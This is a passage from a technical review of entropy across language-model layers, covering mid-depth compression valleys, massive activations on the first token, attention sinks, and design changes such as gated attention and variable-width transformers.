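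Because so many signals work, a fair test of the entropy theory would need models on which different rankings lead to clearly different results. Llama and Mistral may be poor choices for this. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two tests of whether layers are redundant. The first replaces one layer's weights with another's, and the second swaps two layers. Both measure the distance between the layers as the change in the model's next-token probabilities. On Qwen3-8B, pruning by the second test did several times less damage than pruning by the first. On Llama-3.1-8B and an earlier version of Mistral-7B, the choice of test made no real difference to the damage.

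Garcia also found that similar hidden states do not reliably indicate similar function. Removing layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the best layer to remove according to a standard measure of similarity between hidden states, raised perplexity by 9.6%. Removing layer 17, the best according to the trading-places test, raised it by only 2.5%. Entropy increase has the same weakness as the similarity measure because it also describes hidden states without accounting for how later layers use them.

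Finally, accuracy gives only limited evidence about lost information, because in all eleven of the preprint's tests the model chooses from a few given answers. When Men and colleagues removed nine of 32 layers from a compressed version of Llama-2-7B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely changed, from 43.2 to 43.4, but its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8. Removing about as many layers from the uncompressed model almost eliminated its ability to write summaries, cutting its score on XSum, a summarisation test, from 19.4 to 0.7.

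## Pythia, Mamba and BERT: low entropy in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues published entropy curves for language models in December 2024, four months before the Salesforce preprint, and found the low point in a different place. In Pythia, entropy starts high, reaches its minimum around the middle of the network and rises again towards the end. Much of the literature calls this mid-depth valley a "compression valley". The team examined it further in a longer paper in February 2025. They wanted to know why middle layers often give better text features than the last layer.

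### Curves for three kinds of model

All these curves show prompt entropy, the matrix entropy of the token vectors in a single prompt. The text came mainly from WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia's featured articles. The team left out section headings and passages of fewer than 30 tokens.

The comparison covered three models. Pythia-410M is a decoder-only transformer like Llama, with 410 million parameters. Mamba-370M also predicts the next token, but instead of attention it uses a fixed-size summary of the text so far, which it updates at every token. BERT-base, a Google model from 2018, is an encoder whose attention covers the text on both sides of each token, and it was trained to fill in hidden words. The models have 24, 48 and 12 layers respectively, so the plots give depth as a percentage.

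Pythia's curve has a strong dip in the middle, while BERT's stays high throughout. Mamba's is flatter than Pythia's, and Skean and colleagues place it between the other two. (One caption in the 2025 paper groups Mamba with Pythia as changing a lot across layers, but the text and another caption describe it as stable.)

The normalised values range from about 0.6 to 0.9. Because entropy is a logarithm, this range corresponds to a roughly fourfold difference in effective rank for a prompt of 100 tokens, from about 16 directions at 0.6 to about 63 at 0.9.

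### How the valley differs from the two-stage pattern

The valley and the two-stage pattern of Yang and colleagues both include a fall and a rise, but they have little else in common.

| | Mid-depth valley | Two-stage pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Low point | around the middle of the network | layer 3 of 32 |
| Estimator | matrix entropy over the tokens of one prompt | histogram, nearest-neighbour and Rényi estimates |
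| Models | Pythia, with Mamba and BERT for comparison | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B |
| Text | Wikipedia | web pages, Wikipedia, legal and medical text |

The choice of text is unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups used Wikipedia and Yang and colleagues found much the same curve on all four of their text sets. The difference more likely comes from the estimator or the models, but the two studies differ in both, so comparing them can't show which one moved the low point.

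Skean and colleagues also measured Llama-3-8B, a close relative of one of the Salesforce models. The normalised prompt entropy of Llama-3-8B and two fine-tuned versions is roughly between 0.2 and 0.5, well below Pythia's. But they discuss the Llama-3-8B curve only to compare it with the fine-tuned versions, and don't say where its minimum is.

### Prompt entropy and dataset entropy

The 2025 paper also uses dataset entropy, which is computed from a matrix where each row is the average of one prompt's hidden states. Dataset entropy is high when these averages point in different directions.

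Prompt entropy and dataset entropy can each be zero while the other is high. If all tokens within a prompt have the same hidden state, and each prompt's state is perpendicular to those of the other prompts, prompt entropy is zero and dataset entropy is at its maximum. If every prompt instead contains the same varied set of token vectors in a different order, prompt entropy is high, but the average vector is the same for every prompt, so dataset entropy is zero.

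Skean and colleagues nevertheless link prompt entropy to dataset entropy. Under certain assumptions, their theorem gives a dataset entropy of order $\log(D^2/N)$ when prompt entropy is at its maximum and $\log(D^2/N^3)$ when it is at its minimum, where $D$ is the length of the hidden states and $N$ the number of prompts. They conclude that making the hidden states within each prompt more alike can make prompts harder to tell apart.

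The proof does not support this, because it leaves out the division by the sum of the eigenvalues that the paper's definition of matrix entropy requires. With the division restored, dataset entropy depends only on the directions of the averaged vectors, not on their common length. The proof assumes that these directions are random whether prompt entropy is high or low, so dataset entropy is the same in both cases. Under the printed formulas, dataset entropy would also fall as more prompts were added, which is odd. A valley in prompt entropy therefore doesn't imply that the middle layers confuse one text with another.

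### Model size, training and fine-tuning

Skean and colleagues compared five Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters and found that entropy dips more in the middle layers of the larger ones. Pythia suits this comparison because all its models were trained on the same text in the same order. However, the models differ in both width and number of layers, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

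The low entropy in the middle layers also develops during training. Pythia's developers released copies of each model saved at many steps, and the team measured Pythia-410M from step 1 to the final step, 143,000. Prompt entropy fell steadily in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase. The team relates this early-layer stability to the detokenization hypothesis of Lad and colleagues (2024), which holds that the first layers mainly turn raw tokens into a basic representation that later layers can use.

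These checkpoints provide an entropy curve for a network that has learned almost nothing, which the Salesforce study lacked. Skean and colleagues found that, for prompts of 512 random tokens, prompt entropy was flat across the layers at the start of training. This is good evidence that the architecture alone does not produce low entropy at a particular depth. With further training, entropy on these random prompts fell most near the final layers rather than in the middle, so where entropy is lowest seems to depend on the input as well as the model.

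*Part 1* of a LessWrong series on token clusters conflicts with the finding that untrained networks leave entropy unchanged. It reports that tokens collapse onto fewer and fewer dimensions in GPT-2, BERT and the BERT variant ALBERT, and that this happens faster with random weights than with trained ones. The scale of the random weights might explain the disagreement. If they are small, each layer adds little to the residual stream, so the entropy curve has to stay nearly flat.

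Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose, can raise or lower the curve. Qwen2.5-Math is Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics and on chain-of-thought examples, which spell out the steps of a solution. Skean and colleagues found higher prompt entropy in it than in the base model, and less variation between examples. They suggest that chain-of-thought training helps the model keep more context, but the additional mathematical text could equally be responsible, because the comparison doesn't separate the two.

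### Repeated, random and longer prompts

Skean and colleagues also tested Pythia-410M on repetitive input. They took 1,000 WikiText prompts and replaced each token, with probability $p$, by one fixed token from the same prompt. At $p = 0.5$, a sentence about the first gold dollars begins "Mint records Mint Mint Mint gold dollars". As $p$ rose, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. They take this as a sign that the model detects repetition and discards redundant information.

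Some of this drop needs no recognition at all. In Pythia, identical tokens have identical vectors when they enter the first layer, so repetition lowers the entropy of the table before any layer has acted on it. Take 1,000 tokens with perpendicular vectors of equal length, which have an entropy of 6.91 nats. Replacing half of them with copies of a single token leaves one share of 0.5 and 500 shares of 0.001, and the entropy falls to

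$$-0.5\ln 0.5 - 500 \times 0.001 \ln 0.001 \approx 3.80$$

or 55% of the maximum. Only a drop beyond this starting point can reflect something that the layers do. The sharper fall in the middle layers suggests that there is such an effect, but its size is smaller than the full drop.

In a second test, they replaced tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary. This raised entropy, especially in the first few layers, and the team concluded that early layers are more sensitive to noise. Again, the cause may be simpler, because random replacement removes duplicates from the input. Ordinary English often repeats words such as "the" and "of", while random draws from a vocabulary of about 50,000 items rarely repeat. The early layers would show this effect most because they are closest to the input.

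For the third test, the team generated random prompts of 64 to 1,024 tokens. Raw prompt entropy increased with length, and they report, without a plot, that normalised entropy grew more slowly. They infer that each additional token adds less to the overall variety. That would be true of any model, because the maximum possible entropy grows only logarithmically with length, from 4.16 nats at 64 tokens to 6.93 at 1,024. Even if every token added a new direction, each would add less entropy than the one before.

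### Two groups of prompts

At some middle layers of the transformers, the distribution of entropy across individual prompts has two peaks, which the average curve hides. Skean and colleagues described this pattern in 2024 but could not explain it. It was clearest on a set of medical questions and instructions, and it was absent in Mamba.

They tested several explanations for the two peaks. Prompt length had no significant relationship with them, which is consistent with the entropies having been normalised. They also read prompts from both groups and found no difference in difficulty or medical vocabulary. To check whether the low-entropy prompts were texts that the models had seen in training, they built a search index to find matching articles in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia and Mamba. They found identical articles, but these were spread evenly over both peaks.

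The valley in average entropy could come from a moderate fall in every prompt or a steep fall in some. For example, if half the prompts at a layer had a normalised entropy of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, the average would be 0.5, even though no prompt had that value. The two peaks suggest that a steep fall in some prompts contributes to the valley, at least for the medical text.

### Before and after the residual addition

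Skean and colleagues measured entropy at several stages inside each layer to find out where the compression happens. The rescaled input to the attention block and the raw outputs of the attention and MLP blocks showed only mild compression. Entropy was much lower after the model added these outputs to the residual stream. They conclude that the residual connections drive the drop in entropy in the middle layers by filtering information.

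The measurements are useful, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. For example, suppose four tokens have perpendicular vectors in the residual stream, with squared lengths of 97, 1, 1 and 1, and an attention block outputs four vectors of squared length 1, perpendicular to each other and to the stream.

| Stage | Squared lengths | Matrix entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the block | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 |
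| Input after rescaling | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |
| Block output | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |
| Stream after the addition | 98, 2, 2, 2 | 0.28 |

The addition filters nothing out, and the stream's entropy rises from 0.17 to 0.28. The measured value drops from 1.39 to 0.28 at this step because of one long vector that was already in the stream. Rescaling removes that vector's effect on measurements inside the layer, and the addition brings the vector back. A fair test of whether the addition compresses anything would compare the stream before and after the block.

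The team also cites a finding by Csordás and colleagues (2025) that the vectors in the residual stream get shorter in the second half of decoder models. This adds little support because matrix entropy stays the same if all vectors shrink by the same factor. Only a change in their relative lengths or directions can produce a valley.

The experiment matters for comparing studies because a curve measured on block outputs could miss most of a valley that is clear in the residual stream.

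### Does next-token prediction cause the valley?

Skean and colleagues attribute the low entropy in the middle layers to autoregressive training (next-token prediction). In their account, this objective leads the network to drop details about distant parts of the text in those layers. BERT has less need to discard anything because it has the whole passage available at once.

The paper's Mamba results are the main difficulty for this explanation. Mamba is also autoregressive, was trained on the same text collection as Pythia, and is similar in size. The two models differ mainly in architecture, yet Mamba's entropy curve is much flatter. Autoregressive training is therefore not enough to produce a valley as deep as Pythia's.

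The contrast with BERT can't settle the matter either, because BERT differs from Pythia in too many ways. It has a different objective, different training text, attention in both directions and far fewer parameters. It also rescales the vectors after each residual addition, whereas Pythia rescales only the copy that enters a block. BERT's rescaling keeps any one token's vector from growing much longer than the others, which by itself could prevent a valley.

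A comparison with image models is better controlled, since all of them share the same 24-layer transformer design. These models cut a picture into patches and treat the patches as tokens. AIM, which learns to predict the next patch, has both an entropy valley and its best image-classification accuracy in the middle layers. The other four models don't show this combination. ViT learns from labelled pictures, BEiT and MAE learn to fill in hidden patches, and DINOv2 learns from unlabelled pictures in another way. In a July 2025 talk, Skean and colleagues presented the AIM result as the same pattern as in language models. The result does show that the valley isn't peculiar to text.

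Two of the image models fit less well. BEiT has a substantial mid-depth dip in dataset entropy although it is not autoregressive. AIMv2, the successor to AIM, has a valley in prompt entropy but no matching peak in accuracy. According to *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (2024), AIMv2 has an image encoder and a separate decoder that makes the autoregressive predictions. The encoder uses prefix attention, which lets the first patches in the sequence exchange information in both directions. If the valley arises in the encoder, a network can develop one without making next-token predictions itself, though the decoder's objective could still shape the encoder during training.

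Letting attention run in both directions evidently doesn't guarantee high entropy. The two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B start from the same weights and use LLM2Vec, a method that turns a decoder into a text encoder by making its attention bidirectional. Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy was higher than the original model's in the version trained without labels, but lower in the one with an additional stage of supervised training. If one-directional attention were what kept entropy low, both versions should have had higher entropy than the original.

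Other measures of geometry give mixed support to the contrast between encoders and decoders. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) measured anisotropy, the degree to which vectors cluster around a single direction. High anisotropy generally goes with low matrix entropy. In decoders, anisotropy peaked in the middle layers and increased during training, while in encoders it was uniform across the layers. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary locally. It found pronounced compression in the middle layers of an encoder, and in decoders an expansion followed by strong contraction at the final layer. Its estimates of intrinsic dimension were far below the effective rank. The two papers' results may not conflict, because data with a low intrinsic dimension can still spread over many directions, as points on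 a tightly curled two-dimensional sheet do.

A direct test would compare transformers of the same size, trained on the same text, that differ only in their objective or only in their direction of attention. None of these comparisons does that. Skean and colleagues leave the causes of the low entropy in the middle layers to future research. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues have since traced it to massive activations, which are extremely large values that appear on the first token.

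## Llama 3 8B with its largest activations removed

A massive activation is an activation hundreds or thousands of times larger than most others at the same layer. In most decoder-only models, a few of them appear in the hidden state of the first token, usually the BOS token, and stay there through most of the network. In October 2025, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argued that these activations are the main cause of low matrix entropy in the middle layers. Their most direct evidence is that when they prevented Llama 3 8B from producing massive activations, its entropy no longer collapsed.

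### How the first token's vector grows so long

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the largest activations through Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One or two early blocks write huge values into a few columns of the residual stream. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those columns, so the huge values remain until one or more blocks near the end cancel them by adding almost the same values with the opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B, the affected columns are 788, 1384 and 4062, out of 4,096.

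The huge values come mainly from MLP blocks. A Llama MLP block computes two projections of the same input and multiplies them together. In a few output columns, both projections respond to almost the same direction $s$, a vector of length 1. The output in such a column $k$ then grows with the square of the match between the input and that direction:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{h})_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^{\top}\tilde{h})^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2(s,\tilde{h})$$

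Here $\tilde{h}$ is the hidden state after rescaling to length $\sqrt{d}$, and $\lambda_k$ is a constant that is very large for these columns. (The paper omits the square in the last expression.) Most tokens are nearly perpendicular to $s$ and get an ordinary output.

The first token matches $s$ because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. The attention block therefore multiplies it by the same matrix in every prompt, and in trained models this matrix turns almost any token towards $s$. When Sun and colleagues put each of Llama 3 8B's 128,256 tokens in first position, 127,956 produced massive activations. The same tokens rarely do so later in a text. The main exceptions are delimiters such as full stops and line breaks, which attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so the attention block transforms them similarly.

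Massive activations also help create attention sinks. Before each attention block, the model rescales the vector of the first token, BOS. The few huge values in that vector cause the rescaling to shrink the others to almost zero, so the result is nearly the same for every prompt. The token's key is therefore nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that match it. The head then gives most of its attention weight to BOS, whose value vector is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the sinks to a single layer where the first token's vector abruptly grows, and finds them only in later layers.

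### Norm, entropy and sinks across the layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models: Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. At each layer they recorded the normalised matrix entropy, the norm (length) of the BOS token's hidden state, and the sink rate, which is the share of heads whose attention to the BOS token averages at least 30%.

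Entropy drops at the layer where the BOS norm jumps, and the sink rate rises at about the same layer. The curves looked similar for code, web text and harder mathematics. The team also found the pattern in Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but tested each with only one prompt.

Across models, the correlation between the change in BOS norm from one layer to the next and the change in entropy averaged −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The correlation between BOS norm and the sink rate one layer later was weaker, at 0.58. In Llama 3 8B, the BOS norm jumps in the first layer, so the layer-to-layer changes may capture little of the jump. For this model, the team's intervention is therefore much better evidence of the link between BOS norm and entropy than the correlation is.

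The jump occurs at the same layer for every prompt, which the team takes as a sign that the architecture causes it. But if every prompt begins with the same BOS token, the causal mask guarantees this result, because later tokens can't affect the BOS token's hidden state. The architecture also can't be the whole cause, because it stays the same throughout training, while in Pythia-410M the long BOS vector, the low entropy and the sinks all appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000.

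### Why one long vector lowers the entropy

A strong correlation is expected because the BOS token is one row of the matrix used to compute the entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a row with a large enough norm forces the matrix entropy down.

The proof starts from a standard fact about the largest singular value of the table $X$. Its square is the largest value that $\|Xv\|^2$ can take for any vector $v$ of length 1. Trying any particular $v$ therefore gives a lower bound. The team tried the direction of the BOS token, $v = x_0/\|x_0\|$. Entry $i$ of $Xv$ is then $\|x_i\|\cos\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the BOS token, and so

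$$\sigma_1^2 \;\geq\; \|x_0\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i \;=\; M + \alpha R$$

$M$ is the squared norm of the BOS token, and $R$ is the sum of the squared norms of the other tokens. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the BOS token. It is 0 if they are all perpendicular to it.

All the squared singular values add up to $M + R$. The largest share, $p_1$, is therefore at least

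$$p = \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

Given this minimum, entropy is highest when the remaining $1-p$ is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of the table. This gives the upper bound

$$S_1(X) \;\leq\; -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{r-1}$$

As $M$ grows relative to $R$, $p$ approaches 1 and the bound approaches zero. (One step in the printed proof holds only for $p$ above about 0.37, but the bound itself is correct for every $p$.)

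The following table shows the size of the effect in an example with 100 mutually perpendicular tokens. The BOS token has a norm of 100 in every row, and only the norm of the other 99 tokens changes.

| Norm of each other token | Share of the BOS direction | Matrix entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 1.9 |
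| 10 | 0.503 | 2.98 | 0.65 | 19.7 |
| 30 | 0.101 | 4.46 | 0.97 | 86.4 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 1.00 | 100 |

Entropy rises from 0.10 to 4.46 nats, out of a maximum of 4.61, when the norms of the 99 tokens grow from 1 to 30. The tokens' directions don't change, and each token is still as easy to tell from the others as before.

Matrix entropy also depends little on the other tokens once one vector dominates. In the first row, the other 99 tokens are as different from each other as possible, and the entropy is 0.10 nats. If they all had the same hidden state, still perpendicular to that of the BOS token, the entropy would be 0.06 nats. Both values look like a complete collapse on a plot.

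Prompt length also matters, because every extra token adds to $R$. With 999 perpendicular tokens of norm 1 instead of 99, the same BOS token gives a normalised entropy of 0.13 instead of 0.02. Even after normalising, then, valleys from short and long prompts aren't fully comparable. This might help explain why Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found values below 0.5 in Pythia-410M, while the curves of Skean and colleagues stayed above about 0.6. The two groups may also have treated the first token differently.

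The bound is loose in Pythia-410M's early layers, where no massive activation has appeared yet. From layer 5 to layer 15, it nearly equals the measured entropy, and the largest squared singular value almost equals the squared norm of the BOS token. Dropping $\alpha$ from the formula makes little difference in these layers in Pythia-410M or Llama 3 8B. These measurements show that the low matrix entropy in the valley comes mainly from one long vector, rather than from many tokens with similar directions, which can also lower entropy.

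The theorem assumes a single massive row. If $n$ tokens had massive activations in different directions, the effective rank could reach about $n$. A few such tokens would still keep the entropy far below its maximum in a prompt of several hundred tokens.

### Deleting one write to the BOS token

To test the causal claim, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues changed a single step in Llama 3 8B. In the first layer, they left out what the MLP block adds to the BOS token:

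$$x_{\text{BOS}}^{(1)} = x_{\text{BOS}}^{(0)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(0)}(x_{\text{BOS}})$$

All other tokens still received the output of this MLP block, and the weights stayed the same.

Without this one addition, entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. (The paper labels these values as bits, but they are normalised.) The sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1, was zero at every layer. The BOS token's norm stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms.

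The paper's text gives the BOS norm in the unmodified model as about 100 times the other norms, but a caption gives it as 1,000 times. The lower value fits the measured entropy better. In the example with 100 tokens, a factor of 100 gives a normalised entropy of 0.02, while a factor of 1,000 would give about 0.0003.

This is strong evidence that the BOS token's long vector causes the collapse in Llama 3 8B, but the vector doesn't explain all of the distance from maximum entropy. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a normalised entropy of 0.5 means about 10 directions, so the hidden states still share a good deal of structure without massive activations.

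Other models need more than one deletion. In Qwen2 7B, the team removed the MLP's contribution to the BOS token at layers 3 and 4, counting from 0. In Pythia-410M, they did so at layers 0, 5, 6 and 7. Removing only one of these contributions weakened the collapse, and removing all of them eliminated it.

The attention sinks in Pythia-410M remained, so massive activations are necessary for low entropy in this model but not for sinks. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that low entropy and attention sinks are "two sides of the same coin". The team also capped the largest values in Pythia-410M's BOS vector. According to the text, lower caps raised the entropy and generally weakened the sinks, although the effect on the sinks was less predictable. The figure's caption says that compression increased instead, which contradicts both the text and the theorem and is probably a mistake.

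The ablation tracked entropy, attention sinks and norms, but didn't test whether the altered model still predicts text well, so it can't show whether the collapse serves a purpose.

### Why the low point comes early in Llama and later in Pythia

The fall in matrix entropy begins wherever an MLP block writes the massive activation. In Llama 3 8B, that is the first of 32 layers. In Pythia-410M, the main jump comes at layer 5 of 24. Sun and colleagues found the writes in the fourth and fifth of 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B, and in the seventh of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The Qwen2.5 layers match the two that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to alter in its predecessor, Qwen2 7B.

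This partly explains why Skean and colleagues found a later low point in Pythia than Yang and colleagues found in Llama and Mistral. The models differ even when the same team measures them with the same estimator. The explanation is incomplete because matrix entropy in Llama 3 8B collapses within one layer, while Yang and colleagues' entropy curves for Llama-3.1-8B fall until layer 3. Massive activations also affect histograms, but how much depends on the bins. These studies also don't explain why training puts the jump in the first layer of one model and the sixth or seventh of another.

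### Why entropy rises again

Matrix entropy recovers as the norms become more equal. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the average norm of the other tokens starts to rise at about 40% to 60% of the depth, while the BOS norm levels off or falls. The ratio of the BOS norm to that average drops from more than 1,000 to less than 10. In the example with 100 perpendicular tokens, a ratio of 10 gives a normalised entropy of 0.65, and a ratio of about 3 gives 0.97.

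Ordinary accumulation in the residual stream could produce much of this. As Men and colleagues derived for untrained models, it makes vectors longer with depth, but the BOS vector is already so long that the same additions hardly change it. (For all tokens except the first, this growth conflicts with the late shrinkage that Skean and colleagues cite.)

The cancelling blocks make a second, more sudden contribution to the rise in entropy. In Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues found the cancellation in the last MLP block of the network. Any rise in entropy before that block must therefore come from the other tokens' vectors getting longer or changing direction. In Llama-2-7B, the cancellation comes one layer earlier. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put more weight on the lengthening of the other tokens' vectors, and say that the BOS token keeps some of its extra length to the end.

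Gemma 7B develops the same imbalance differently. All its tokens have very long vectors from the start, which the team attributes to the embedding table. The BOS vector stays long while the others shrink, then grow again in the late layers. Entropy depends on the ratio of the norms, so it can still form a valley even if the BOS norm never jumps.

### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues built these results into a general account of how language models process text, with three phases.

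In the first phase, up to about 20% of the depth, attention heads spread their weight widely and mix information between tokens. The team's mixing score, the average entropy of the attention weights, is about 0.7 or higher. In the second phase, from 20% to 85%, massive activations lower the matrix entropy and create attention sinks. The mixing score falls to between 0.3 and 0.4, and many heads do almost nothing. The team suggests that this prevents over-mixing, in which repeated averaging would make all the token vectors alike. In the third phase, the norms of the token vectors become similar, and many heads switch to narrow patterns, such as attending to the current token or the previous one. The team interprets this as refining the next-token prediction and uses the phases to explain why different tasks work best at different depths.

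The description of attention has good support. The team took prompts from 20,000 educational web texts and compared those that produced strong sinks with those that produced weak ones. The two groups differed in how strongly the middle layers attended to the BOS token, but hardly at all in how much mixing occurred in the early layers. The third phase depends partly on the architecture. Bloom 1.7B, the only model in this comparison without rotary position embeddings (which encode token positions inside the attention calculation), returned to broad mixing in its last layers.

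The boundaries fit some models badly. Llama 3 8B develops its massive activation in the first layer, so its mixing phase covers about 3% of the network. The paper acknowledges that this phase can be as short as one layer. The second phase is also less uniform than its name suggests, because the norms start to even out around its middle.

The claim that the middle layers compress the text is the least well-supported part of the account. The theorem shows that a long BOS vector lowers matrix entropy, and the example shows that this can happen without any change to the other tokens. When the BOS token dominates matrix entropy, the measure can't be used to tell whether the middle layers also discard details of the text.

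### Models with fewer sinks or smaller activations

If attention heads use the BOS token as a way to do nothing, a model with another way to do nothing might not need that token. The gpt-oss models are a good test of this because each of their attention heads has a learned extra term in the softmax, which can absorb attention weight without adding anything to the output.

In an appendix, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that gpt-oss-20b nevertheless has massive activations, a matrix-entropy valley and BOS sinks in the middle layers. The sinks grow and shrink from one layer to the next. They suggest that this follows the model's alternation between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to nearby tokens, which often can't reach the BOS token. They also hypothesize that massive activations remain because the BOS token may still supply a constant vector for the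 model to add. The extra softmax term can't supply one because it absorbs weight but has no value vector.

Changing how the model rescales its vectors works better. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. The following table gives the results.

| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
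|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input rescaling only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function (DynamicTanh) in place of rescaling | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Attention gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

The first three alternatives keep most or all of the sinks but have much smaller activations. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), a change to the attention mask also strengthened the sink while the hidden states' norms shrank substantially. Together with the surviving sinks in Pythia-410M, these results are convincing evidence that attention sinks don't require massive activations.

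These models would also allow a clean test of the theorem's importance. If long BOS vectors cause the valley, models with sinks but no massive activations should have a much shallower one, whereas the valley should remain if the sinks cause it. Sun and colleagues did not publish entropy curves for these models.

#### Gated attention

The gates in the last two rows of the table reduce both sinks and massive activations. A gate multiplies the output of an attention head by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's hidden state:

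$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(x_i W_g) \odot y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the head's output for token $i$, $x_i$ is the hidden state, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate lets a head set its output close to zero without attending to the BOS token. In the baseline model of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), massive activations and sinks begin at the sixth layer. In the gated version, activations grow gradually with depth and no layer has a significant sink.

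The closest available measurement of entropy in gated models comes from Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. They trained Pythia-style models with and without gates on the same data. Gating raised the average effective rank from 89 to 153 in the 410-million-parameter model and from 111 to 185 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

However, they measured this rank on the output of the attention heads, not on the residual stream, and they first put every column on the same scale. By this measure, even the ungated models are far from collapse, using around 100 directions for 512 tokens. Skean and colleagues had also found that block outputs are only mildly compressed, while the residual stream is compressed much more. The higher rank in the gated models is therefore not direct evidence that the valley has gone.

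Kim and colleagues' measurements of norms on the residual stream are more relevant. They took the hidden state with the largest norm in each sample and averaged that norm over layers and samples. Gating reduced the average from 379 to 108 in the smaller Pythia model, and from 11,855 to 146 in a Qwen model with 1 billion parameters. If the other tokens' norms stayed the same, the ratio $M/R$ would fall by a factor of about 12 in the Pythia model and more than 6,000 in the Qwen model. The theorem's upper bound would then no longer force a deep entropy valley in the gated Qwen model. Only an entropy curve for its residual stream could confirm that the valley is absent. After long enough training, linear classifiers recovered about as much information on the next token from the gated Qwen model as from the ungated one.

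#### Variable-width transformers

*Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) directly compares residual-stream entropy for a different design, using models trained with middle layers narrower than their early and late ones. The residual stream keeps its full width throughout, but a narrow layer reads and changes only some of its columns. The other columns stay unchanged until a wider layer uses them again. The narrowest layer is at 75% of the depth and has 30% of the width of a comparable standard model.

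In a standard model with 2 billion parameters and 40 layers, normalised matrix entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers. In the variable-width model of the same size, it fell somewhat in the early layers but did not collapse, and it stayed higher through the narrowest layer to the end. The curve does not show how the design achieves this, because by the theorem either a shorter BOS vector or longer vectors for the other tokens would raise the entropy.

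The variable-width model also predicted text slightly better than the standard model. Its training loss was 2.726, compared with 2.751, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.32, compared with 16.96. Its average accuracy on 11 benchmarks was 57.2%, compared with 56.1%. Wu and colleagues found that variable width lowered loss at all four dense model sizes they tried, from 200 million to 2 billion parameters, and in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. The mixture-of-experts model's average benchmark accuracy did not change.

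The design saves some computation and memory too. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width $d_\ell$, so a variable-width model has as many parameters as a standard model of width $d$ when

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d_\ell^2 = d^2$$

The average width is then always below $d$ if the widths vary. At 2 billion parameters it was 10.9% lower, which reduces the memory needed for stored keys and values by the same proportion. Training also took 2.5% less computation. Wu and colleagues estimate from curves fitted across the model sizes that a variable-width model could match the standard model's loss with 22% less computation. These savings are partly theoretical for now, because current training software works best when all layers have the same width.

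A model at this scale evidently doesn't need a deep valley to predict the next token well. The experiment doesn't show that avoiding the valley caused the improvement, because the design also moves parameters from the middle layers to the early and late ones. The loss also depends on how the bypassed columns are restored. In models with 500 million parameters, copying them back gave a loss of 3.099, while replacing them with the output of a learned projection gave 3.150. The standard model, whose width is constant, had a loss of 3.138.

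## How activation size and outliers change histogram and nearest-neighbour estimates

Matrix entropy depends on the relative lengths of the token vectors, so a first token with a massive vector can sharply lower it. Yang and colleagues found the two-stage pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with other estimators, which respond to size differently. A single extreme activation can push a histogram estimate almost to zero but barely changes a nearest-neighbour estimate. Doubling every activation raises a nearest-neighbour estimate by one bit (0.69 nats) per dimension. It raises a histogram estimate by anywhere from zero to that amount, depending on how the analyst sets the bins.

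### Hidden states get longer with depth

In *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, Shin (2026) recorded the norms of 474 hidden states from 36 short prompts at five depths of a Llama-3.1-8B model.

| Layer | Median norm | Typical activation | Largest norm | Bits per dimension added by growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.8 | – |
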